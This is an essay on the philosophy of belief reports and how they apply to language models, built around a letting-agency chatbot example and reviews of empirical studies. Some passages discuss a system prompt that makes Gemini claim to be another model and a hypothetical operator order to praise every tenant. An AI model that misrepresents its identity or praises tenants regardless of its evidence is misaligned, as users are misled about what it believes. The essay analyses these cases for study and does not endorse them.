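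Mathematical mistakes are difficult for any account that uses sets of possibilities. There is no possibility in which 2 + 2 = 7, so a person who believed it would leave no possibility open and would count as believing everything. Tancredi and Sharvit (2022), in *Belief or consequences*, use inference instead. On their account, a report is true for a particular judge, such as the speaker or a listener, if the judge can infer the that-clause by provisionally accepting things that the judge takes the believer to believe. The judge may add premises of her own. In their example, Mary writes on a test that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 and that 1 + 4 = 7. Her teacher can then make two different reports:

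| Report | Premise from Mary | Other premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mary believes 2 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 | 1 + 4 = 5, from the teacher |
| Mary believes 2 + 2 = 7 | 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 | 1 + 4 = 7, also from Mary |

The teacher can't go on to report just any mathematical belief, because these premises don't support just any conclusion.

Tancredi and Sharvit take the added premises to be things the judge believes, whether or not they are true. Their account differs from Blumberg and Lederman's when Jane is wrong about both Ann's age and Pete's view. Blumberg and Lederman hold that Ann's real age makes Jane's report true, while Tancredi and Sharvit hold that the report is true for Jane because she can infer it from what she believes about Ann and Pete. But when Jane says that what the doctor thinks about Fred depends on his blood type, she seems to be talking about Fred's blood and not about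 anyone's opinion of it, which fits Blumberg and Lederman's account better.

### What the reporter can know and what the listener learns

If Blumberg and Lederman are right, a reporter can speak truly without being in a position to know it. Suppose Jane guesses that the doctor thinks Fred shouldn't eat gluten, and asserts it. If Fred has type AB blood, she is right, but she couldn't find that out by learning more about the doctor's mind. She would need a blood test, much as the traveller to Twin Earth would have needed chemistry. By asserting a guess, she also breaks Williamson's rule that people should assert only what they know.

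Adam is in a stranger position because the beliefs are his own. If line 5 is true, as Richard thought in 1983, then Adam could truly tell Beth that he believes she is in danger, yet he would sincerely deny it. If Crimmins and Perry are right, his denial is correct. But "The man watching you believes that you are in danger" is then true and about his own beliefs, and he can't discover this by examining them, because he would first have to find out who is in the phone booth.

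What a listener learns from a report depends on whether they know which information the reporter added. If Ann's father knows that she is six and that Pete has never heard of her, he learns from Jane's report what Pete would say if somebody told him about Ann. If, like Jane, he wrongly thinks that Ann is five and that Pete's view is about five-year-olds, Jane's report will strengthen his mistake about Pete, even though the report is true. He might then sign up a child who really is five, relying on an opinion that Pete has never held.

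The question at issue can also change between conversations. Blumberg and Lederman discuss a case from Ernest Sosa in which a respectable citizen, Fiery, secretly starts fires, and the public knows the culprit only as the Metropolis Pyromaniac. After the police chief blames the Pyromaniac on television, Fiery's accomplice congratulates Fiery's wife by saying, "Everyone knows that Fiery laid last night's fire." Later she reassures her son that no one knows that Fiery laid it. Both remarks are acceptable, because the accomplice takes into account that Fiery is the Pyromaniac, while Fiery's wife leaves that information out. If the son had overheard only the accomplice, he might have thought the police had identified Fiery. Blumberg and Lederman have no general theory of which question a conversation makes relevant, so a listener can't use their account to work out in advance which information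 to include.

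## Reporting what a model believes when its context is hidden

Someone who reports what a chatbot believes usually sees only part of the text it is working from. Suppose a letting agency's chatbot helps landlords choose tenants, and the agency protects tenants' privacy by using numbers instead of names. Ana asks the chatbot about tenant T-114, who wants to move into a flat she owns. The agency's software copies T-114's record, which shows three years of rent paid on time, into the chatbot's context window. The chatbot tells Ana that T-114 is reliable, meaning that T-114 pays on time. Ana doesn't know that T-114 is her brother Luis, and nothing in the context window mentions Luis or Ana's family.

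People could report what the assistant believes in at least three ways:

- "It believes T-114 is reliable."
- "It believes of Luis that he is reliable."
- "It believes Ana's brother is reliable."

Philosophers developed their analyses of such reports for human believers. Applying them to T-114 is an inference that assumes the assistant can have beliefs. Published experiments have tested how models handle reversed questions, different languages and role-play, but not reports like these three.

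### Three reports about one tenant

The report about T-114 is true de dicto, because "T-114" is how the assistant identifies the tenant. The record should also affect related tasks, such as advising Ana on what deposit to ask for.

The report about Luis is de re, so the assistant doesn't need to have come across his name. The report is true if T-114 is Luis and the assistant's belief is connected to him in the right way. Like Adam at his window, Ana could sincerely deny a true report. She probably would, since as far as she knows, nobody has told the assistant anything about her brother.

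The report about Ana's brother can be read de dicto or de re. It resembles a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in which Sally thinks a man laughing across the room is happy, without realising he is her brother. The report is false on the de dicto reading, because the assistant doesn't think of T-114 as Ana's brother. On the de re reading, it is as good as the report about Luis. Zhang and Davidson's participants accepted de re reports more readily when the believer merely lacked information than when the believer was mistaken. The assistant has no false belief about who T-114 is, so listeners who know the facts might accept the report.

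If Ana could read the whole context window, she could check that the assistant has the record and no information about her family. She still couldn't learn that its belief is about Luis, because that fact is in the agency's tenancy files.

### What the reporter cannot see

Users normally see their own messages and the chatbot's replies. Several other things can affect whether a report is true:

| Hidden from Ana | How it could matter | Reading affected |
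| --- | --- | --- |
| The system prompt | The operator may have ordered the assistant to praise tenants, so its praise may not express a belief | Both |
| Retrieved documents | A document may identify T-114 as Ana's brother, which would give the assistant that way of thinking of him | De dicto |
| Earlier turns | A colleague using the same conversation may have started a game in which every tenant is a saint | Both |
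| The model version | One version may connect two labels that another treats as separate | De dicto |
| Whether two labels name one person | The assistant's opinions of "T-114" and "Luis" may be about one man | De re |

These are the most direct effects, but one hidden fact can have several. A retrieved document might also contain another tenant's payments, and switching models partway through a conversation might also change which believer "it" refers to.

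Two labels for one person cause the most trouble when the context contains conflicting information. Suppose the software also retrieves a former landlord's email complaining that Luis always pays late. If the assistant doesn't connect the email with the record, it may believe that T-114 is reliable and that Luis isn't. Anyone who knows that T-114 is Luis can then say that the assistant believes Luis to be reliable and also believes him to be unreliable. Ralph's beliefs about Ortcutt conflicted in the same way. Even if Ana saw both documents, she would think the assistant had ordinary opinions about two men.

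### An order to praise and a missing record

Now suppose the email isn't there, but the system prompt tells the assistant to describe every tenant as reliable. The record is still in the context window, so the assistant may well believe that T-114 pays on time. But it would have described a tenant a year behind on rent in the same words. Ana's report may be true, but the assistant's praise doesn't give her a good reason to make it.

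In another variation there is no such order, but Ana's colleague Ben opens a new conversation and the software fails to retrieve the record. If "it" refers to the instance, the verdicts are:

| Report | Ana's conversation, with the record | The same, with an order to praise every tenant | Ben's conversation, without the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It believes T-114 is reliable" | True | Probably true, but the praise is not evidence for it | False |
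| "It believes of Luis that he is reliable" | True, if a record number connects the belief to him | Probably true, on the same condition | False |
| "It believes Ana's brother is reliable", read de dicto | False | False | False |
| "It believes Ana's brother is reliable", read de re | True, on the same condition as the report about Luis | Probably true, on that condition | False |

Ana can say "the assistant believes T-114 is reliable" while Ben says it doesn't, and both can be right because they are talking about different instances. But Ana is wrong if they mean the weights, and Ben is wrong if they mean a persona that is the same believer in every conversation.

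The main accounts of belief differ most when the assistant has been ordered to praise everyone. A representationalist asks whether some inner state still represents "T-114 pays on time" as true and affects what the assistant does. An interpretationist asks which explanation best predicts the assistant's behavior, and can predict the praise from the order but would use a belief about T-114 to predict how the assistant will handle T-114's deposit.

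These accounts could disagree outright if the order had wider effects. Suppose the assistant also recommended small deposits for tenants in arrears and counted on their rent when it planned Ana's budget. An interpretationist might conclude it believed these tenants were reliable. A representationalist could deny this if the assistant's activations still marked them as late payers and that information affected other answers. A dispositionalist might call this an in-between case of belief.

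### Whether a record number is enough

Reports about Luis also raise the question of whether the assistant has a singular belief about him, because it has only a number and a list of payments.

Numbers can work as names, and T-114 has the kind of history that Kripke's theory of names requires, as Cappelen and Dever present that theory in *Making AI Intelligible*. The agency gave Luis the number when he signed his first lease, and its staff and software have used it for him since. His payments also produced the information in the record, so he played a part in giving the assistant a way of thinking of him, as Kaplan required.

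Kaplan's vividness requirement is harder to meet, since the record gives the assistant almost no idea what Luis is like. But Kaplan allowed vividness to depend partly on people's interests, and a landlord may care more about three years of payments than about a tenant's face.

The number could refer to Luis even if the information recorded under it didn't come from him. Suppose a clerk had entered another tenant's payments under T-114 by mistake. Mandelkern and Linzen's reasoning about "Peano" implies that the assistant would still have a belief about Luis, but based on another person's payments. If the agency had instead given the number to a new tenant after Luis left, the belief would probably be about the new tenant, and the reports about Luis would be false.

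Suppose instead that there is no record, but the system prompt contains the information that every tenant has passed a strict payment check. Before anyone mentions T-114, the assistant may have the general belief that all the tenants are reliable without having a belief about Luis in particular. On Blumberg and Lederman's account, "It believes Luis is reliable" could still be true in a conversation about whether Luis is a tenant, as in the case of Pete and Ann. Its truth therefore wouldn't show that the assistant has a singular belief about Luis.

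The record is a better reason to attribute a singular belief to the assistant than the general information is. On a causal view of reference, a record number seems to be enough for such a belief, provided that the assistant has whatever intentions the use of a name requires. It isn't enough if a believer must also be able to recognise the person, or distinguish him from others without the number.

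### The reversal curse

If the assistant retrieved a document identifying T-114 as Luis, it could use either label. It might do so less successfully if it had learned the connection in training, because models can answer differently depending on which label a question contains.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts that always gave a description before a name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model supplied the right name for 96.7% of descriptions, but the right description for only 0.1% of names. They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could say that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Overall, it could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but identified the celebrity from the parent's name in only 33%.

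The problem didn't arise when the fact was in the context window, so the same sentence could affect the T-114 assistant differently depending on where it appeared. If "T-114 is Luis" were in a retrieved document, the assistant could probably answer questions about Luis from T-114's record. If the sentence were only in its training data, the assistant might be able to identify T-114 as Luis but not give Luis's tenant number. A user who saw only the answers couldn't tell whether the sentence had been in the context window or only in the training data.

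Later models do much better, though the difference hasn't disappeared. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They first checked whether a model could supply each fact when given the passage leading up to it. On facts that passed this check, GPT-5 without reasoning correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% of reversed questions. Reasoning reduced the gap from nine percentage points to two. On multiple-choice questions, reversed facts were no harder for the models than facts in the original direction.

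The multiple-choice results suggest that the models have the information but sometimes fail to recall it. Similarly, someone who can't think of an actor's name but immediately picks it out of a list probably knew it all along. A reporter who concludes from one failed question that a model lacks a belief may likewise be wrong.

A model that can recall a fact in both directions may still store each direction separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in missing parts of sentences. This raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on reversed facts about fictional celebrities to 45%, while ordinary training left its base model near zero. But the activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't tell whether a difference in activations came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts.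 The researchers acknowledge that a more complicated connection may exist.

An interpretationist can attribute one belief to a model that answers both questions correctly, however it stores the information. A representationalist has to decide whether two separate states with the same content are one belief or two. "It believes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" could be true either way, but a listener learns little from the report about which questions the model can answer.

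### One claim in two languages

A change of language can have a similar effect. In an example from *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), a model correctly says in Arabic that Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia but fails to give his country in English or Swahili. Someone who asked only in English would probably report that the model had no correct belief about where he was from.

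In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters on 1,500 claims, each in the same eight languages. They asked for a verdict of true or false and measured how well each model's preference for "true" separated true claims from false ones. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Llama-3B scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic. Across the models and languages, models gave a wrong verdict in another language on 15.7% of the claims they judged correctly in English.

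In Arabic, Llama-3B's activations contained much more information about truth than its verdicts did. A probe of those activations scored 0.871 on the same Arabic claims. Ahmad and colleagues shifted and rotated the activations for each language to line up with those for English. They calculated the correction from 750 claims and tested it on the other 750. Llama-3B's Arabic score rose to 0.841 without any change to its weights. But slightly more than half of the average gap between English and the other languages came from weaker information in the activations, and the rest from the models' failure to use the information that was there.

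The accounts of belief differ on this case. Before the correction, Llama-3B's Arabic verdicts were close to guesses, so an interpretationist has little reason to attribute beliefs about these claims to it in an Arabic conversation. A representationalist might say that it had the beliefs but couldn't access them. That answer is open to doubt, because in Arabic the information had almost no effect on the verdict.

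Kripke's Pierre accepts "Londres est jolie" and rejects "London is pretty". He has a firm opinion in each language, so by Disquotation he has two conflicting beliefs. Llama-3B looks similar, but it mostly guesses in Arabic, so by the same principle it has a belief in English and perhaps none in Arabic.

Pierre needs somebody to tell him that Londres is London. Ahmad and colleagues' correction also depends on matching two languages, since it worked less well when they scrambled the pairs of translated claims. But it aligned the languages in general, without giving the model any facts about the claims in the test. Pierre needs the specific fact, because he could understand both languages perfectly and still not know that the two names refer to one city.

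Models' opinions sometimes match Pierre's case more closely. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports how eight models answered questions from Swiss referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Mistral gave the same answer in all four languages on only 50.0% of the votes. It answered yes to 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. Disquotation and Translation would require a reporter to say that Mistral both supports and opposes some of the same proposals. This inconsistency is harder to excuse in a model that can translate the questions than in Pierre, since the model could work out that they mean the same thing.

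The strongest models in these studies were much more consistent. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and Claude on 93.8%. On questions of fact, *SWORD* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected false statements about equally well across languages, while LLaMA 3.1 and Mistral Nemo showed a clear difference in performance between Western and Asian languages.

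Some gaps remain for less widely known facts. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin et al., 2026) tested six models on subjects that had a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages tested. Reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy by 6 percentage points. When the model considered where the fact came from and then chose a language to reason in, accuracy rose by 15 points. So a model may fail to answer a question in one language even though it learned the answer in another.

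These experiments tested what models had learned in training, so they don't show that the assistant would judge T-114 differently if Ana asked in Spanish. But they give her reason to be careful about translating its answers into reports of what it believes in general. She could say instead that it gave a certain answer when someone asked in English. *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (2024) similarly recommends talking about Pierre's particular belief states instead of asking whether he has a certain type of belief.

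### A changed belief or a role

When a model's answers differ between languages, the differences may also reflect what it treats as appropriate for its audience. All 11 models in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) found that the language of a question changed how three models assessed the war in Ukraine. A model might have different beliefs in different languages, or it might be answering as a typical writer of each language would.

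The same uncertainty affects any report based on what a model says in a context the reporter can't see. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes an experiment in which a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept calling itself Qwen even after a user said it could stop role-playing. When the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", the same user message made it call itself Gemini again. The paper's explanation is that the plain statement changed Gemini's belief about its identity, while the instruction to pretend only had it play a role.

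One objection is that Gemini was only obeying its system prompt. The paper answers that "Pretend you are Qwen" was also an instruction, and its effect didn't last. That answer isn't decisive, because a model told to pretend knows which role it can stop playing, while a model told that it is Qwen may not think the message about role-playing applies to it, whether or not it believes the prompt. Gemini could also give up the false identity when the researchers showed it convincing evidence that it wasn't Qwen, which is better evidence of belief.

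The T-114 case can raise the same problem. Suppose the record showed late payments, the system prompt stated that every tenant pays on time, and the assistant told Ana that T-114 was reliable. It might have believed the system prompt over the record, or it might have been playing an agent who always speaks well of tenants. These tests could help to separate the two explanations, though the predictions are inferences:

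| Test | If it believes that T-114 pays on time | If it is playing a part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell it to drop any role and answer again | It repeats the claim | It mentions the late payments |
| Add a bank statement confirming the late payments | It withdraws the claim | It goes on praising T-114 |
| Ask how much rent Ana can count on receiving by the first of next month | It includes T-114's rent | It allows for a late payment |

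No single test would be enough, because an assistant with strict orders might stay in its role when a user tells it to stop, and a stubborn believer might ignore the bank statement. The question about rent is more useful because answering it doesn't call for praise. Researchers could make it more precise with the matched bets and decisions from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. If the order to praise changed what the assistant said about tenants but not which bets it accepted on their next payments, that would be good evidence of role-play.

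A probe could easily mislead researchers. Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. Its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The readings of a probe trained on ordinary questions also reversed, although Gemma is very unlikely to have changed its belief about whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Before using a probe reading to support a claim about T-114, researchers would have to show that an instruction to pretend doesn't change the reading in the same way.

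Ana can't run a probe or read the system prompt, but she can ask the assistant about next month's rent, or about a tenant she already knows is months behind. If the assistant calls that tenant reliable too, she should stop treating its praise as evidence of what it believes about T-114.

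## How models report what people believe

Chatbots report people's beliefs too. Suppose Ana tells the letting agency's chatbot that T-114 always pays late, then asks it to draft an email about her concerns. The chatbot has to state her opinion correctly even though T-114's record shows that she is wrong. It must distinguish what is true, what Ana thinks, and what she has been able to see. Ana is wrong because she has never seen the record, and she will probably go on believing that T-114 pays late until somebody shows her the payments.

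Psychologists use a story about Sally and Anne to test whether children can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The psychologist then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. A child who says the box has confused what Sally believes with where the marble is. To answer correctly, the child has to take into account that Sally didn't see Anne move it.

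### Confirming a false belief

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested something that looks easier, because the user states the belief. Their benchmark, KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), has 13,000 questions across 13 tasks, which include checking facts and confirming what the user or somebody else believes. In one task the user says, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the model chooses between yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. The 15 models in this first version of the study answered correctly 92.1% of the time when X was true, but only 54.4% when X was false.

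The version that the researchers published in a journal in November 2025 covered 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the averages:

| | Models older than GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4o and later models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in checking true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in checking false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
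| Shortfall on false beliefs, "I believe that..." | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Shortfall on false beliefs, "Mary believes that..." | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models were much better at recognising falsehoods but only slightly better at confirming that a user believed one. They had almost no trouble reporting false beliefs held by a third person, Mary.

In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, who led the study, gives the example of a user who says he believes humans use only 10% of their brains and then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT calls the 10% figure a myth instead of answering. Zou thinks this matters because good advice has to start from what the person believes. He was surprised that models designed for reasoning were inconsistent too.

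One possible defense of the models is that people rarely ask whether they themselves believe what they have just said. A listener might reasonably take the question to mean "Am I right?", and correcting the user would then be helpful. This would also explain why the models did better with Mary, since it is normal to ask what somebody else believes.

### How the wording changes the answer

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated this task with 18 expressions in place of "believe". They tested ten open-weight models on 500 true and 500 false claims. With "believe", the models confirmed true beliefs 28 percentage points more often than false ones. The gap grew to 49 points with "I am certain" and 50 with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", it reversed to −14 points.

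According to Nguyen and Salim, the models check whether the claim is true when they should check what the user said. In one case, a user supposed that the First Crusade was meant to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B pointed out that the rulers were Muslim and answered that the user did not suppose this. In a sample of 9,000 answers, about 43% had written reasoning that consisted mainly of such fact-checking. When the claim was false, those answers were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest.

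This explanation also fits the reversed gap. A user who doubts a true claim is wrong, so a model that answers according to whether the user is right will tend to deny that she doubts it.

The link between fact-checking and wrong answers could have had another cause, such as the difficulty of the question, so Nguyen and Salim varied the instructions. Telling the models that "your job is not fact checking" raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling them to check the facts lowered it to 37.2%. The results for "believe" varied greatly between models:

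| Model | True beliefs confirmed | False beliefs confirmed | False beliefs confirmed when told not to fact-check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85% | 28% | 90% |

Qwen 3.5, the newest family in the study, includes some of the worst performers, so the problem persists in newer models. But adding one sentence of instruction nearly eliminated it, which suggests that these models can report a false belief but answer a different question without that instruction. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models such as Claude or GPT.

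Reducing the attention that Llama 3.1 8B paid to the claim while writing its answers raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% and barely affected its ability to check the same claims. The same change made little difference in most of the other models, so this part of the explanation is less well supported.

The figure for "I vaguely remember" may overstate the problem. "She remembers that the shop was open" normally implies that the shop was open. So if the claim is false, a model could reasonably answer that the user only seems to remember it, but the benchmark counts this as an error. "I am certain" doesn't imply that the claim is true, though, and its gap was almost as large.

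### Learning about the world from a belief report

In KaBLE, the facts about a subject interfere with a model's report of what someone thinks about it. A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat someone's opinion as a fact. If a user says that her brother believes London is the capital of France, the model should treat this only as information about her brother.

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, measured how far models make this mistake. They took 3,462 facts, replaced the right answer in each with a wrong one, and expressed the result in 19 ways, for a total of 65,778 items. Some items stated the falsehood outright, while others presupposed it, attributed it to an authority or a relative, or put it in the tone of someone talking to a child. After each item they asked two questions, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is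 London the capital of France?" They counted only the cases where the model knew the right answer beforehand and then gave a consistent pair of replies:

context-following rate = C / (C + M)

C is the number of cases in which the model's answer matched the text, and M is the number in which it matched what the model had learned in training. If C is 30 and M is 60, the rate is 30 out of 90, or one third.

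Across the 16 models analyzed, belief reports were among the least persuasive forms, along with counterfactuals, questions such as "Isn't London the capital of France?", and hedged claims. Commands to remember the falsehood, appeals to authority, and the child-directed tone were among the most persuasive. Larger Llama and Gemma models gave the text's answer less often than smaller ones did.

The models were therefore right to give belief reports less weight than most other forms. But this result only compares the forms with each other, so belief reports may still have misled a model in some cases. Du and colleagues also asked only about the facts. A model could ignore the brother's opinion about London when answering a question about France and still fail to say what his opinion was if asked.

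### Beliefs that the text never states

KaBLE's users state their beliefs, but reporters often have to infer a belief from what somebody saw, as in the story about Sally, which doesn't include where she thinks the marble is. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reviews work on earlier language models, which could handle some stories of this kind but did worse than people and often failed after small changes to the story.

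*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-3-70B gets such questions right. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see into the other's container, and unless the story says otherwise, neither knows what the other did. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

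The model finds Carla's answer by looking back at earlier words, using labels that record the order in which things appeared:

1. It labels Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first person, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second.
2. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", next to that word's own label, "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their labels to the end of the prompt. These match the labels stored at "coffee", and the match retrieves "second drink", but not yet the word itself.
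4. It uses "second drink" to look back again and retrieve "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues tested this account by copying activations from another story, in which Carla and the cup came first and the drink was tea. They inserted these activations at the end of the original prompt. Inserting them after layer 56 of the model's 80 layers changed the answer to "tea", because by then the model had already retrieved the word. Inserting them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer". The account predicts this answer, even though Carla's drink isn't beer in either story, because the copied activations meant "first drink" and the first drink in the original story was beer.

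If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model needs a further step. It gives that sentence a label, and at later words it uses a copy of the label to retrieve information about Carla. The model can then answer that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues could change the answer from "unknown" to the right drink by copying in activations from a story where one character could see the other. They are less sure exactly what information the model retrieves, since stories with only two characters can't settle it.

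The experiments on "tea" and "beer" are strong evidence for the account, because few rival explanations would have predicted "beer". But they used only stories that the model answered correctly, so they explain its successes better than its failures. The researchers found the same mechanism in two other models.

Most of these steps would work just as well for a question that isn't about Carla's beliefs, such as which drink she poured. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) also attributes success on a test of this kind to general mechanisms for detecting divergence. Such mechanisms could apply to many cases that don't involve minds, such as an old photograph of a blue cup that someone has since painted red.

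### Where models separate belief from reality

The lookback account explains how a model works out what Carla thinks, but a model may also be told what someone thinks. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) compared the two cases in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. A stated belief appears in the text, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue". For an inferred belief, the model reads that Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. It has to work out that Carol thinks the cup is blue.

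When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the model's answer changed in about 99% of cases. Adding a sentence about what Anna could see hardly ever changed the answer about her stated belief. The models therefore used what the character saw only when the answer depended on it.

The models nevertheless represented stated and inferred beliefs in much the same place. The researchers looked for a small part of the activations that controlled the answer, which they call a value slot. When they copied this part from a text about a red cup into one about a blue cup, the answer changed from "blue" to "red". They then measured transfer, which is how much control a slot found with one kind of question kept when used on another. A score of 1 means the slot kept all its control, and 0 means it had no more than a random part of the activations would. Between stated and inferred beliefs, transfer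 was 0.74 to 0.97 in models with only pretraining. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B with further training, transfer was only 0.47 from stated to inferred beliefs, but 0.89 in the other direction.

The researchers next gave the models both a belief and a fact: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A slot found with questions about Anna's belief also controlled the answers about reality, so it holds a colour without determining whether that is the colour Anna believes the cup to be or its real colour.

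A second part of the activations, at the end of the question, makes that choice. Steele and colleagues call it a router. To find it, they used prompts that ended "The cup is", which models usually complete with the real colour, red. They replaced part of the activations there with activations from a text about somebody's belief concerning a different object of a different colour, such as a green box. The answer became "blue" in every case and never "green". The copied part had therefore told the model to give Anna's colour without supplying a colour of its own. A separate router selects reality, and neither could do much of the other's job:

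| Transfer between belief and reality | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value slot | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Routers | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The models also use these routers when nobody has copied anything in. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2 reduced its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 95.6% to zero, while removing random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

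A probe on the colour word's activations could still distinguish with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality, but the slot that controlled the answer didn't depend on this information. A researcher who saw only the probe's result could easily have concluded that the model marks the colour itself as believed or real.

These findings may explain the KaBLE errors. If a question doesn't clearly direct a model to the user's belief, the model may answer according to reality, as it does with "The cup is", even though it has stored what the user said. An instruction not to check facts would then help by directing the model to the belief. Neither research team tested this, and a cup's colour in a story differs from a fact the model learned in training.

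The 3-billion-parameter models failed the task about the painters, which required inferring a belief from what someone saw, but the 7-billion-parameter models passed it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. Questions about beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks, were harder. Steele and colleagues report that base models failed these even at 32 billion parameters, but a prompt that led the 7- and 14-billion-parameter base models through the reasoning raised their accuracy to 100%. So here too, a wrong answer didn't mean a model lacked the ability. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models' representations of other people's beliefs were sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and that editing the activations could correct wrong answers.

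### Tests of the de re and de dicto readings

A reporter also has to choose words for the things a belief is about. In *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?*, Kamath and Bradford (2023) tested whether RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, was sensitive to the difference between these two readings of a belief report. They gave it sentences such as "Mary believes that a dentist is singing", followed by "I met" and a gap for a pronoun. On the de re reading, there is a real dentist whom the speaker could have met. On the de dicto reading, there may be no such dentist, so the pronoun should refer to Mary.

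"That dentist" picks out a real person whichever verb comes before it. And if Mary sees a dentist singing, there is a dentist. Kamath and Bradford therefore expected the model to favour Mary most strongly after "believes" with "a dentist". They generated over a million test items and subtracted the model's score for the dentist from its score for Mary or John, with these typical results:

| Kind of verb | "a dentist" | "that dentist" |
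| --- | --- | --- |
| "believes", "wants" and similar | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| "sees", "hears" and similar | 2.6 | −0.6 |

RoBERTa was sensitive to both the verb and the choice between "a" and "that". The verb should have mattered little with "that dentist", but it mattered about as much as with "a dentist". Kamath and Bradford concluded that the model had learned the two clues separately but not how they combine.

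Later the same year, *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (2023) tested whether chatbots of the time could reason their way to the right reading of an ambiguous description. The chatbots were unreliable, and did worst when the right reading was de re, which they tended to reject by inventing extra conditions for it to meet. People can also find de re reports harder to accept, as Zhang and Davidson found with the poetry competition, but their participants did not have to reason their way to a reading. Both sets of models are now far out of date, so we can infer little from these tests about what current chatbots can do.

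KaBLE and the stories about drinks and cups don't fill this gap, because their questions refer to things in the same words as the text. A harder test would tell a chatbot that T-114 is Luis and that Ana doesn't know this, then ask whether Ana believes her brother pays late. A plain "yes" could be true de re and still mislead her family. A good reporter would say that Ana thinks T-114 pays late but hasn't realised that T-114 is her brother. If the chatbot also lacked this information, it would have the same problem as Adam at his window.

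### Reporting beliefs without having any

A model that passes these tests can attribute a claim to the right person without treating it as true, and can revise the attribution when that person sees something new. This is most of what ordinary belief reports require. But a spreadsheet could also report Anna's beliefs correctly, with one column for the real colour of each cup, another for the colour Anna thinks it is, and a formula that updates her column whenever she sees someone repaint a cup. Nobody would think the spreadsheet had beliefs itself.

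Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found count as beliefs, and Prakash and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of conscious reasoning. Hofweber and colleagues argue that false beliefs are defective, which is a reason to separate the question of whether a model represents a person's belief from the question of whether the model holds that belief itself. If the value slot holds "blue" for Anna and the cup is red, the slot is still correct as long as it matches what the text says about Anna. It therefore can't be the model's own belief that the cup is blue, because that belief would be defective.

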